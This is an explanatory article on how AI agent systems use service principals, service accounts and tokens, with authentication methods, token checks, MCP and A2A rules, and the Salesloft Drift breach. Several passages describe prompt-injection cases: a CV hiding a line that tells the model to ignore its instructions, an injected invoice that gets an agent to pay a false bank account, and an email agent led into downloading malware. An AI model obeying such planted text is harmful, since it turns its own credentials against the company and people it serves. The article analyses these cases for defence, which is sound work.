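# Service principals and service accounts as attack targets in AI agent systems

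## What are service principals and service accounts, and where do AI agents use them?

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The closest equivalent in Microsoft's cloud is a service principal, which is the identity of one application inside one organisation's directory. Programs use both to log in to databases, storage and other programs without human involvement, and companies relied on them long before language models existed.

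AI agents have increased the number of service principals and service accounts. An AI agent is software in which a language model decides what to do next and other programs carry out the decision. An agent system therefore consists of several programs that call one another, and each call needs an identity. Identities that software uses are called non-human identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity.

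### Identity, credential, permission, role

An identity lets a computer system tell one user or program from another. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context. A name alone doesn't prove identity, so a program also presents a credential, such as a secret, key, certificate or token. The system authenticates the program by checking that credential. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", where a process is a running program.

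After authentication, authorization determines whether the identity may do what it has requested. A payroll program that presents a valid key and then requests medical records passes authentication but fails authorization. Neither check establishes who holds the key, so a thief who copies it can authenticate as the payroll program and get access to everything the program is authorized to use.

A permission allows one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as listing projects or reading files in a storage bucket. Administrators rarely grant permissions individually, and Google Cloud doesn't allow it. Instead, they grant a role, which is a collection of permissions, to a principal, which is any person or program with an identity. They grant the role on a particular resource, and the choice of resource matters as much as the choice of role. A role granted on a storage bucket applies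 only to that bucket, but the same role granted on a project applies to every bucket in the project, and granted on the whole organisation it applies to every project too.

### What each platform calls a program's identity

Each organisation that uses Entra ID, Microsoft's directory service, has its own directory, called a tenant. When a developer registers an application, an application object is created in the developer's tenant and serves as a template. Each tenant where the application runs has its own local copy, called a service principal. In Microsoft's example, a company called Adatum builds an HR application that two other companies, Contoso and Fabrikam, use. The application object is in Adatum's tenant, and each of the three companies' tenants has a service principal. Administrators at Contoso and Fabrikam consent to permissions for their own copies, so the application can have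 wider access at one company than at the other. Semperis, which sells identity security products, describes the service principal as the object that receives tokens, holds permissions, appears in sign-in logs and is targeted by attackers.

A managed identity is a service principal with no application object behind it. Microsoft's cloud creates and replaces its credentials, so developers never handle them. A system-assigned managed identity belongs to a single cloud resource, such as a virtual machine, and is deleted with it. An administrator can attach a user-assigned managed identity to several resources, and it remains after they are deleted. Semperis considers this convenient for operations but a security drawback.

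Google Cloud uses the older term, "service account". According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, the usual way to give a program an identity is to attach a service account to the machine that runs it. Every application on that machine can then authenticate as the account. A service account is also a resource, so an administrator can grant other people and programs roles on it, including one that lets them impersonate it and use everything it can reach. Anyone checking who can read a storage bucket therefore has to look for both the accounts with access to it and everyone who can impersonate them.

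Google Cloud automatically creates default service accounts when a customer turns on certain products. Depending on the organisation's settings, these accounts may automatically receive Editor, a very broad role, on the whole project. Google blocks that grant by default, but only for organisations created after 3 May 2024. Google also creates and manages accounts called service agents, which are unrelated to AI agents and let Google's own products act in a customer's project. For example, one service agent lets the logging product write its records into the customer's storage. Customers cannot use a service agent directly. They can see which roles it holds, although the default view hides those roles.

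The equivalent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the identity and access management (IAM) role. AWS's *IAM roles* describes it as an identity with permissions but no password or permanent key of its own. A program assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for a session. A trust policy lists who may assume the role, and a permissions policy lists what the role may do. AWS also uses the term "service principal", but for the identity of one of Amazon's own services.

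Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its version of a service account is the ServiceAccount, which belongs to one namespace, a subdivision of the cluster. Each Pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, gets a ServiceAccount. If the person deploying the Pod does not choose one, the Pod gets the namespace's default account, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. That account can do almost nothing inside the cluster until someone grants it more permissions. If two components in a namespace are deployed without chosen accounts, they share the default identity, and a permission granted for one goes to both.

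The vocabulary overlaps badly, above all in the word "role".

| Platform | Identity of a customer's program | Identity of the platform's own services | What "role" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra | Service principal (a managed identity is one kind) | Service principals of Microsoft's applications | A set of permissions |
| Google Cloud | Service account | Service agent | A set of permissions |
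| AWS | IAM role | Service principal; service-linked role | An identity |
| Kubernetes | ServiceAccount | ServiceAccount | A set of permissions |

### The components of an agent system

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for NIST, describes the basic cycle of an agent system. The system takes in instructions, fetches more context based on them, processes the results, may take action, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this cycle several times, fetching data and tools for the language model each time.

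Larger systems divide this work among components that run separately. An orchestrator receives the task and assigns each part to a component. Sub-agents, which have their own instructions and often their own model, do the specialised work. A tool server turns a model's request into an operation in other software, such as a database query or a payment. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that agents use to find and call tools. A memory store keeps facts between steps and between tasks, and a code sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs the model has written. The orchestrator calls the sub-agents and the sandbox, the sub-agents call the tool servers, the tool servers call the business software, and nearly every component calls the memory store. A tool server therefore has to verify the identity of its callers and prove its own identity to the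 software it calls.

The language model produces text but does not log in to any system itself. The component around it turns the text into a call and makes that call under whatever identity the component has.

The identity an agent uses depends on the platform and on when the agent was deployed. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and running agents, an agent identity is a service principal in Entra that represents the agent while it runs. Agents created there before a recent redesign share one identity per project, while newer agents each get their own. On Google's Agent Runtime, the agents a customer deploys share service accounts, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. The default is a service agent with predefined permissions, but a customer who wants finer control can name a different account. Google's newer alternative, Agent Identity, gives each agent an identity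 that other workloads do not share by default and that nobody can impersonate.

Microsoft says it treats agents as a separate kind of identity because it designed ordinary service principals for static, deterministic workloads. A nightly backup job makes the same calls every night, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs, but an agent chooses its calls as it runs. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to establish least privilege (granting only the permissions a task needs) for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

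Organisations seem to be well behind what the products support. Otsuka and colleagues cite survey figures, gathered by others, showing that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that work for any program holding them. The rest let agents borrow human employees' credentials. Results of such surveys vary a good deal with who answers, but the order of magnitude fits the older defaults at Google and Microsoft.

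An invented example will make the parts easier to follow. A company pays its suppliers through an agent system with six components:

- an orchestrator, which picks up each new invoice and sees it through to payment
- a document reader, a sub-agent that opens the invoice and extracts the supplier, the amounts and the bank account number
- a payments agent, a second sub-agent, which prepares the payment
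- an accounting tool server, the only component that should touch the company's accounting software
- a memory store, which holds the extracted figures and the history of each supplier
- a code sandbox, which runs short programs to check that the line items and the tax add up

### Acting for itself or for a user

A component can act on its own authority or on a user's. When it acts on its own authority, it presents its own credential, and its own permissions determine what it can do. When it acts on delegated authority, it presents a token that represents a particular user's agreement to let it act for them. Google Cloud's example of delegated authority is an agent that looks up a user's tasks in Jira, a project tracker. An agent that reads from another Google Cloud service as part of its own work acts on its own authority.

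An agent that acts with a user's delegated authority carries different risks from one that acts on its own authority. Suppose an assistant answers employees' questions from the company's files. If it uses delegated authority and the file service enforces each employee's permissions, a junior employee who asks for the board's salaries gets nothing, because that employee isn't allowed to open the file. If it acts on its own authority, the file service checks only the assistant's account, which presumably has access to everything that any employee might ask about. The assistant then has to refuse the request itself, and a language model may not do so reliably.

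An agent can use delegated authority only when there is a user to delegate it. In the invoice system, supplier invoices arrive overnight, when no user is present, so every component acts on its own authority. The company could change this for the last step by requiring a clerk to approve each payment. The payments agent would then call the accounting tool server with authority delegated by the clerk.

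The logs also differ depending on whose authority is used. When an agent with Google's Agent Identity acts for a user, the logs show both the agent and the user. Logs of components acting on their own authority can be much less informative, a problem older than AI agents. Google Cloud acknowledges that it can be hard to tell from a service agent's log whom the service agent was acting for, and it has added the original requester's name to some service agents' logs.

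### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a component that a caller induces to use permissions the caller lacks, on the caller's behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy, whose 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

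No check had failed. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one to use for each file. Cloud services have the same problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains that when one Amazon service writes to a customer's storage, a storage policy that names only the service authorises it without restricting who can configure it to write there. An outsider who knows the storage's name can configure the same service to write there, unless the owner adds a condition restricting on whose behalf the service can act.

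Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well comply, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single text, and nothing inside the model separates the two.

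David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it keep its authorities separate. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix a language model this way, so designers should concentrate on limiting what the model's tools can do. The identity behind each call is therefore important, because it limits what a successful injection can achieve. Anyone can attempt an injection in the invoice system by sending the company an invoice, because the document reader will read all of it, including text too small or pale for a person to notice.

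### The invoice system with one account and with six

The table lists the nine calls between the six components, followed by three calls to services outside the system. When each component has its own account, a call carries the name of the component that made it, rather than the name of a single account shared by all six.

| Call | Purpose | One shared account | Six accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator → document reader | Read a new invoice | invoice-system | orchestrator |
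| Document reader → memory store | Save the extracted figures and bank account number | invoice-system | reader |
| Orchestrator → code sandbox | Check the arithmetic | invoice-system | orchestrator |
| Code sandbox → memory store | Fetch the line items to check | invoice-system | sandbox |
| Orchestrator → memory store | Compare with the supplier's earlier invoices | invoice-system | orchestrator |
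| Orchestrator → payments agent | Prepare the payment | invoice-system | orchestrator |
| Payments agent → memory store | Fetch the amount and bank account number | invoice-system | payments |
| Payments agent → accounting tool server | Match the purchase order and schedule the payment | invoice-system | payments |
| Accounting tool server → memory store | Record the outcome | invoice-system | tool-server |
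| Document reader → company mailbox | Open the invoice file | invoice-system | reader |
| Accounting tool server → accounting software | Enter the payment | invoice-system | tool-server |
| Memory store → cloud storage | Load and save its records | invoice-system | memory |

The shared account needs every permission that any component needs. The code sandbox only needs to read some line items, but it runs under an account that can open the company's mailbox and enter payments in the accounting software. The accounting tool server cannot distinguish the payments agent's requests from those sent by the document reader or the sandbox, because they all arrive as invoice-system.

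With six accounts, the tool server can accept requests only from the payments account, and the accounting software can accept them only from the tool-server account. If a prompt injection compromises the document reader and it tries to schedule a payment directly, the tool server refuses. But the document reader can still save a false bank account number in the memory store, because writing there is part of its job. The payments agent then fetches the number and schedules the payment under its own valid identity, much as Hardy's compiler used its own authority to overwrite the billing file.

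## How does one component prove its identity to another?

With six accounts in the invoice system, the accounting tool server can refuse every caller except the payments agent, but only if the payments agent sends a credential that the other components cannot produce. The five methods in common use differ mainly in what the component has to store and how long a stolen credential works.

### A static API key

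Whoever runs the accounting tool server generates a long random string, keeps a record of it, and gives a copy to the developer of the payments agent. The developer puts the string in the agent's configuration. The agent sends it with every request, and the tool server looks it up.

A thief who has the key needs nothing else to use it, from anywhere, until somebody cancels it. Each request sends the whole key over the network, so any software that records full requests also records the key. The tool server can tell components apart only if each has its own key, and survey figures in Otsuka and colleagues suggest that many companies share keys between components.

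### The OAuth client credentials grant

OAuth is a family of standards that let programs use a service through tokens with limited permissions. It adds a third party, the identity provider, called the authorization server in OAuth's documents. The client credentials grant is the variant for programs that run without a user. The payments agent stores a client ID and a secret and sends both to the identity provider, which checks them and returns an access token. The agent then presents the token to the tool server, which never receives the secret. Someone who breaks into the tool server can therefore steal a token that expires, but not the secret needed to get new ones.

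The client secret is as durable as an API key. An attacker who has it can silently authenticate as the application until someone rotates it, according to Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials*, which recommends a key pair instead. The agent stores a private key, and the identity provider stores the matching public key. To get an access token, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that names the agent, the identity provider and an expiry time. The key never leaves the agent, so a thief who intercepts the statement can use it only until it expires, which is five minutes in the project's sample code, and would need the private key for lasting access.

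The identity provider has to check that the statement is addressed to it. Otherwise, a malicious identity provider can take a statement it received from an agent and use that statement to log in as the agent at an honest provider. *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which sets internet standards, requires identity providers to reject any statement addressed elsewhere.

### A token from the metadata service

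A component on a cloud machine can avoid storing a long-lived credential by requesting tokens from the cloud provider's metadata service, which code on the machine can reach at a local address. The provider issues a token for the identity attached to the machine, and the component requests a new one when that token expires.

When a component gets its token from the virtual machine's metadata service, there is no stored secret for a developer to leave in a file. But if a payments agent and a code sandbox share a virtual machine, and nothing blocks the sandbox from the metadata service's local address, both can get the same token. To steal the token, an attacker must either run code on the machine or induce a program already there to fetch the token and return it. A copied token works until it expires, but an attacker who still has access to the metadata service can get new ones.

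### A Kubernetes token for one audience

Kubernetes can issue a token to each Pod instead of each machine. If a Pod's configuration requests one, the cluster signs a token that names the Pod's ServiceAccount, one audience and an expiry time. Software on the machine writes the token to a file inside the Pod and replaces it before it expires. The payments agent reads the file and sends the token to the tool server, which either verifies the signature with the cluster's public key or sends the token to the cluster to be checked. Checking with the cluster is slower, but the cluster rejects a token once its Pod is gone, even though the signature is still valid.

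A thief has to read the file or capture the token in transit, and can then use the token only at the tool server and only until it expires.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for running agents on Kubernetes that uses these tokens, but does not measure how well it resists attacks. Every agent and every class of tool server gets its own ServiceAccount. Pods that never call Kubernetes itself, especially code sandboxes, get no automatic token, because model-written code could read the token file as easily as the component can. The large cloud providers also issue short-lived credentials based on a Kubernetes identity, so the memory store could load its records from cloud storage without keeping a cloud key.

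### Mutual TLS with a SPIFFE identity

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a signed document linking a name to a public key. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and each side proves it holds the matching private key by signing part of the opening exchange. Neither private key crosses the network, so the tool server cannot record the payments agent's credential and reuse it elsewhere.

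The difficulty is getting the first certificate to a component that has no credential yet. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE runs a helper program on each machine. When the payments agent requests an identity over a local channel, the helper gets the calling process from the operating system and that process's Pod and ServiceAccount from Kubernetes, so it doesn't rely on information supplied by the agent. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate for a name such as `spiffe://example.com/payments` and renews it as long as the component runs.

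To impersonate the payments agent, an attacker must copy its private key before the certificate expires or run code inside the agent. Running a different program on the same machine is not enough if the registered entry is specific to the payments agent.

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and a related IETF effort as the most mature option for authenticating agents, but note that it authenticates only the container, not the content. A payments agent following instructions hidden in an invoice still has a valid certificate.

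### A decoded access token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs, which consist of named fields and a signature. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* standardised the fields so that identity providers and services from different vendors could understand one another's tokens. Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) dates the final standard to 2021, nine years after OAuth 2.0. Duende, which sells identity software, considers the format universal among major providers, but some differences remain. For example, Microsoft Entra lists delegated permissions in a field called `scp` instead of `scope`.

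The payments agent might present this token when it asks the accounting tool server to schedule a payment. The first block is the header, and the second contains the fields, known in the standards as claims.

```json
{
  "typ": "at+jwt",
  "alg": "RS256",
  "kid": "key-12"
}
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "payments",
  "client_id": "payments",
  "aud": "https://accounting-tools.example.com",
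  "scope": "orders.match payments.schedule",
  "iat": 1796091000,
  "exp": 1796091600,
  "jti": "b81f-4407"
}
```

- The issuer, `iss`, is the identity provider that created and signed the token.
- The subject, `sub`, is the identity the token represents. The payments agent is acting on its own authority here, so the subject is its own account.
- The audience, `aud`, is the one service that may accept the token.
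- The scope lists what the token covers, in this case matching purchase orders and scheduling payments.
- The expiry time, `exp`, is in seconds since the start of 1970. It corresponds to 02:20 UTC on 1 December 2026, ten minutes after the time of issue, `iat`.

In the header, `typ` marks this as an access token and `kid` identifies the signing key. The signature covers every field, so changing "payments.schedule" to something else would invalidate the signature. The signature doesn't hide the contents, so anyone who obtains the token can read it. Because it is a bearer token, they can also use it.

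### What the receiver has to check

The fields have no effect unless the tool server enforces them on each request.

| Check | What can happen if the receiver skips it |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the issuer's public key | Anyone can write a token that names any component |
| The issuer is one that the receiver trusts | An attacker can run an identity provider and sign a token for "payments" |
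| The type is "access token" | A caller can present another kind of signed token, such as a record of a user's login |
| The expiry time has not passed | A token copied from an old log keeps working |
| The audience is the receiver itself | Any other service that receives a token can use it here |
| The scope covers the requested action | A token for matching purchase orders can also schedule payments |
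| The subject may make this call | Every component with an account at the identity provider can call the tool server |

The audience check is easy to leave out because the system works normally without it. Suppose an attacker takes over the memory store. The payments agent calls the memory store for every invoice, and each call includes a token that the attacker can now read. The attacker forwards one of these tokens to the accounting tool server. Its signature, issuer, type and expiry time are all valid, and its subject is "payments", which the tool server allows. If the scopes are as general as "read" and "write", the scope check passes too, and the attacker can schedule payments. A tool server that checks the audience refuses the token because it was issued for the memory store.

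Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires tool servers to make this check. It also forbids them from forwarding the tokens they receive to the software behind them, so the accounting tool server must get a separate token for the accounting software. If it forwarded the payments agent's token, the accounting software would have to ignore the token's audience to accept it, and would log the tool server's actions as the payments agent's.

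None of these checks identifies the sender of a bearer token. An attacker who steals the token above from the payments agent can use it at the tool server until its ten minutes run out. If the token is bound, as certificate-bound and DPoP tokens are, the attacker must also prove possession of a private key.

### Token exchange and the actor claim

When a clerk has to approve each payment, the payments agent acts on delegated authority. The clerk logs in to an approval page, which sends the payments agent a token with the clerk as subject and the payments agent as audience. The agent can't forward that token to the accounting tool server, which would reject it for having the wrong audience. The agent needs a new token with the same clerk as subject and the accounting tool server as audience.

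Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard better known by its number, RFC 8693, specify how to get one:

1. The payments agent sends the identity provider two tokens: the clerk's, as the subject token, and its own, as the actor token. It asks for a token that the accounting tool server will accept for scheduling payments.
2. The identity provider verifies both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a `may_act` field that names who is allowed to.
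3. The identity provider issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the tool server.

The new token looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": { "sub": "payments" },
  "aud": "https://accounting-tools.example.com",
  "scope": "payments.schedule",
  "exp": 1796119200
}
```

The subject is now the clerk, and the actor claim, `act`, records that the payments agent is acting for the clerk. The tool server can log both names and, as Podala Narasimha recommends, allow only actions that both are permitted to take, so that a clerk with a low payment limit doesn't gain a higher one by going through the agent. The claim doesn't show whether the agent is doing what the clerk wanted.

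The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no actor claim and looks exactly like one the clerk obtained by logging in. The tool server then can't apply different rules to agents, and an investigator reading its log can't tell the agent's actions from the clerk's.

Longer delegation chains are harder to verify. If the accounting tool server exchanges the token again to call the accounting software, the new token can list the tool server as the current actor and nest the payments agent inside that claim as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are for information only, and the receiver should base its decision on the subject and the current actor. The exchange itself does not guarantee that permissions shrink at each step. Otsuka and colleagues argue that they must, so that no sub-agent gets more permissions than the original user allowed, but they found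 no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF as an individual draft, notes that current specifications lack a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token or to state what type of entity an actor is. A tool server that wants to treat AI agents more strictly than ordinary programs therefore needs a private agreement with the identity provider about how to mark them. Entra issues tokens to agent identities through its own two-step exchange.

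### Authentication in the Model Context Protocol

The payments agent probably reaches the accounting tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Authorization is optional in the 28 July 2026 version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). A developer can therefore publish a tool server that complies with the protocol but accepts calls from anyone who can connect to it.

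For tool servers that do restrict access, the rules depend on the connection. A tool server that runs as a local process, exchanging text directly with the program that started it, should take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. That permits a static API key. A tool server that communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, should follow a procedure based on OAuth:

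1. The client, which is the component calling the tool server, makes a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and points to a document that names its identity provider.
2. The client identifies itself to the identity provider and opens a browser, where the user approves the access.
3. The identity provider issues an access token. The client must name the tool server when it asks for the token, so that the provider can set the audience.
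4. The client sends the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. The tool server must verify each time that the token is meant for it.

The third step depends on the identity provider. Clients must name the tool server even to providers that don't support the feature. Such a provider may issue a token without the right audience, which the tool server must then reject.

A client whose token has too narrow a scope gets a refusal that lists the scopes it needs, and it may then request them from the identity provider. When a component acts for a user, the user can be asked to approve the wider access. A component acting on its own authority may make the same request without a user's approval, so only the identity provider's settings limit what it gets.

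The July revision also requires a client to compare the issuer named in an identity provider's response with the one it recorded at the start (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). This counters a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who controls one identity provider tricks the client into sending that provider a code or token issued by another. Clients also may not reuse one identity provider's credentials with another.

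All of this assumes a user at a browser, but the invoice system runs overnight with no user present. The project offers the client credentials grant as an extension for such cases. According to Model Context Protocol, the extension is never active by default and needs explicit support from the client. In July 2026 Zuplo, which sells API management software, said the extension was still a draft and found no client listed as supporting it, although the project's Python and TypeScript libraries did. A company that writes its own payments agent can use those libraries, or fetch a token itself and attach it to each request.

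The specification leaves the inner workings of the identity provider to whoever runs it. It also leaves token lifetimes to local choice, but recommends keeping them short. The company has to decide which scopes exist and which components may call which tools.

### Authentication in Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for handing work from one agent to another, as when the orchestrator asks the payments agent to prepare a payment. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as ordinary business applications. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a document that gives its address, its skills and the kinds of authentication it accepts. The caller reads the card, obtains a credential separately, and sends that credential with every request.

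A2A has stricter requirements than MCP on whether to authenticate, but it gives developers more freedom in how to do it. The receiving agent must authenticate every request, and production systems must use encryption. But an API key can satisfy the authentication requirement, and token details such as lifetime and audience depend on the method the developer picks. The agent must also check that every request is authorized and show callers only the tasks they are allowed to see, but its developer defines the permissions.

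Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's Agent Card and changes only the address. If the orchestrator already has a token for the real payments agent and trusts the false card, it will send the token to the attacker, who can use it at the real agent because the token's audience is correct. Developers can sign their cards, but A2A doesn't require it. A valid signature shows that the card hasn't changed since the key's owner signed it, but the caller still has to decide whether to trust that owner. Ghumare ranks checking signatures above all other security work on an A2A client.

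A2A also lets an agent pause a task until it receives a credential or a person's approval. If the caller is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request on to them. Ghumare stresses that the pause grants no permission, and that a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that asked, because any agent that relayed it could read it. If the payments agent paused for the clerk's approval and the clerk's token came back through the orchestrator, a compromised orchestrator could reuse the token before it expired to approve a different invoice.

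## Why do attackers want these identities?

An attacker with a valid credential can do everything its identity is allowed to do, and no employee gets an unexpected login prompt. Most of the weaknesses that make software identities easier to take over than people's accounts predate AI agents. An August 2025 intrusion through Drift, an AI chat product, involved several of these weaknesses.

### The Salesloft Drift intrusion

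Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Companies connect Drift to their other systems, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. A customer approves the connection once, and Drift then holds OAuth tokens that give it access to that customer's data. These include refresh tokens, which Drift can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

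The intrusion began months before the thefts. The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded material, added a guest user and set up workflows, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for customers' connections. In CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, a Google analyst said that one token stolen from Salesloft had let the attackers reach the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

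*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of its investigation, reports that attackers stole data from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers counted a customer's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported records in bulk. They automated the work with a Python tool and deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

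They then searched the stolen data for more credentials: AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues consider this the main purpose of the campaign. The attackers presumably searched support cases because customers sometimes paste keys into them when asking for help. As of late August, Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its ongoing investigations.

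Salesloft issued its first alert on 19 August. The next day, it worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Google said the attacks stopped. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace.

Salesloft first said the intrusion affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts set up to use Drift, not to the rest of a customer's Workspace. Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

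Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", while Salesforce reported a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and the 22 are only those that came forward, so the number that lost data probably lies between the two.

CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft also had not said how the attackers entered its GitHub account, how they reached the AWS environment, or why the tokens were there.

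### Weaknesses older than AI agents

Many companies ask employees for a second proof of identity when they log in, such as a code from a phone. A program has no phone, and nobody is present to approve a prompt. Microsoft lists this inability to perform multifactor authentication among the differences that put software identities at higher risk. *SVR Cyber Actors Adapt Tactics for Initial Cloud Access*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its British and other partners, describes how Russian intelligence hackers exploited this by guessing the passwords of service accounts. One method was password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on many accounts. A second factor on employees' logins wouldn't have stopped the Drift thefts either, because the attackers presented tokens from connections that the customers had already approved.

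Programs also tend to have standing permissions, which apply all the time. An employee can request extra access for an afternoon, but a program that runs overnight needs access when no administrator is available to grant it. In the invoice system, the payments agent can schedule a payment at any hour, whether or not an invoice has arrived, so a thief can choose when to misuse that access. These permissions are often broad too. The Russian group in the CISA advisory, also called Midnight Blizzard, broke into Microsoft in an attack involving a test OAuth application. That application had high privileges in Microsoft's live systems, according to The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025).

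A long-lived secret gives attackers more time to find and use it. Companies leave secrets unchanged partly because replacing one means updating every program that uses it, and any program they miss stops working. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally published an access token on GitHub that stayed valid for more than two years and gave access to 38 terabytes of internal data. A token for the Internet Archive's systems sat in a code repository for 22 months, and attackers used it to take 7 terabytes of data. Aembit, which sells identity security products, reports in *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* that the stolen data included credentials for the Archive's support system, which attackers used later. The first credential in the Drift attack also led to data containing more credentials.

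A shared credential gives a thief the permissions of every program that uses it and makes the theft harder to respond to. If all six components of the invoice system use one key, cancelling it stops every payment, and the log doesn't show which component leaked it. An administrator who isn't sure the key has leaked may well hesitate to cancel it.

Many software identities have no clear owner. When an employee leaves, the personnel department normally tells somebody to close the account, but no such notice goes out when a program is retired. Microsoft notes that companies often have no formal process for creating, reviewing and removing software identities. DZone, a site for software developers, describes confusion within companies over whether the identity, IT or security team is responsible for them. Unused accounts are useful to attackers because nobody is around to notice a strange login.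 The Russian hackers used abandoned accounts of former employees. In some cases, after a victim forced everyone to reset their passwords to drive the hackers out, the hackers got back in by logging in to an inactive account and following the reset instructions.

Misuse is also hard to spot in the logs. Thousands of requests at three in the morning would look odd from an accountant but normal from a program that copies records between systems. The attackers in the Drift case sent their queries through Salesforce's standard programming interface and used common software labels. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, their traffic resembled that of a legitimate integration.

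Finally, other components trust a software identity. The accounting tool server accepts calls from the payments agent that it would refuse from an unknown caller, and Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens for the same reason. Salesforce said the thefts did not come from a vulnerability in its core platform. An attacker can therefore reach a well-protected component through a poorly protected one. Permissions are supposed to narrow at each step of a delegation chain, but according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, they often don't. When they don't, an attacker who takes over the last and least important agent in the chain can still have most of the first agent's permissions.

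### What AI agents add

To misuse a conventional program's service account, an attacker has to obtain the credential or find a flaw in the program. With an AI agent, the attacker can also get the model to use the credential, without obtaining it.

This is possible because agents read text from strangers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six government agencies in five countries jointly published, gives the example of an agent that monitors a company's email. An attacker sends a phishing message with instructions for the agent, which then downloads malware. The invoice system's document reader is exposed in the same way, and keeping its credential secret would not prevent the attack.

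The model's freedom to choose actions also makes two of the older weaknesses worse. Administrators who can't predict which calls an agent will need are likely to grant more permissions than any one task requires. They also have a less reliable baseline of normal behaviour to compare the logs with. *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Sophos, also describes this problem. A backup account that suddenly reads payroll files is easy to spot, but an agent may read them because someone asked it a question about pay.

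Agents also connect to many systems at once. A useful assistant may need access to the calendar, customer database, file store and mailbox, and an attacker who takes it over gets a way into each. Sophos adds that agents can create other agents, each with new credentials, without human involvement. The technology does seem to allow this, but Sophos gives no figures on how often it happens.

The Drift intrusion is evidence for only one of these additions. Drift was valuable to the attackers because it held tokens for hundreds of organisations and several kinds of system. Google's account describes stolen tokens, not a manipulated language model. An ordinary scheduling product with the same tokens would have been just as good a target.

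### Survey evidence

Two large 2026 surveys of security staff give some idea of how often these weaknesses occur, but they can't show what attackers want.

*2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 76% of organisations saw some growth in non-human identities. Some headlines misreported this as a 76% increase in the number of identities. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed more than 500 professionals, 85% of them in the United States. Sponsors paid for the research, but Greene (2026) says in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* that they had no part in the survey's design, data collection or analysis.

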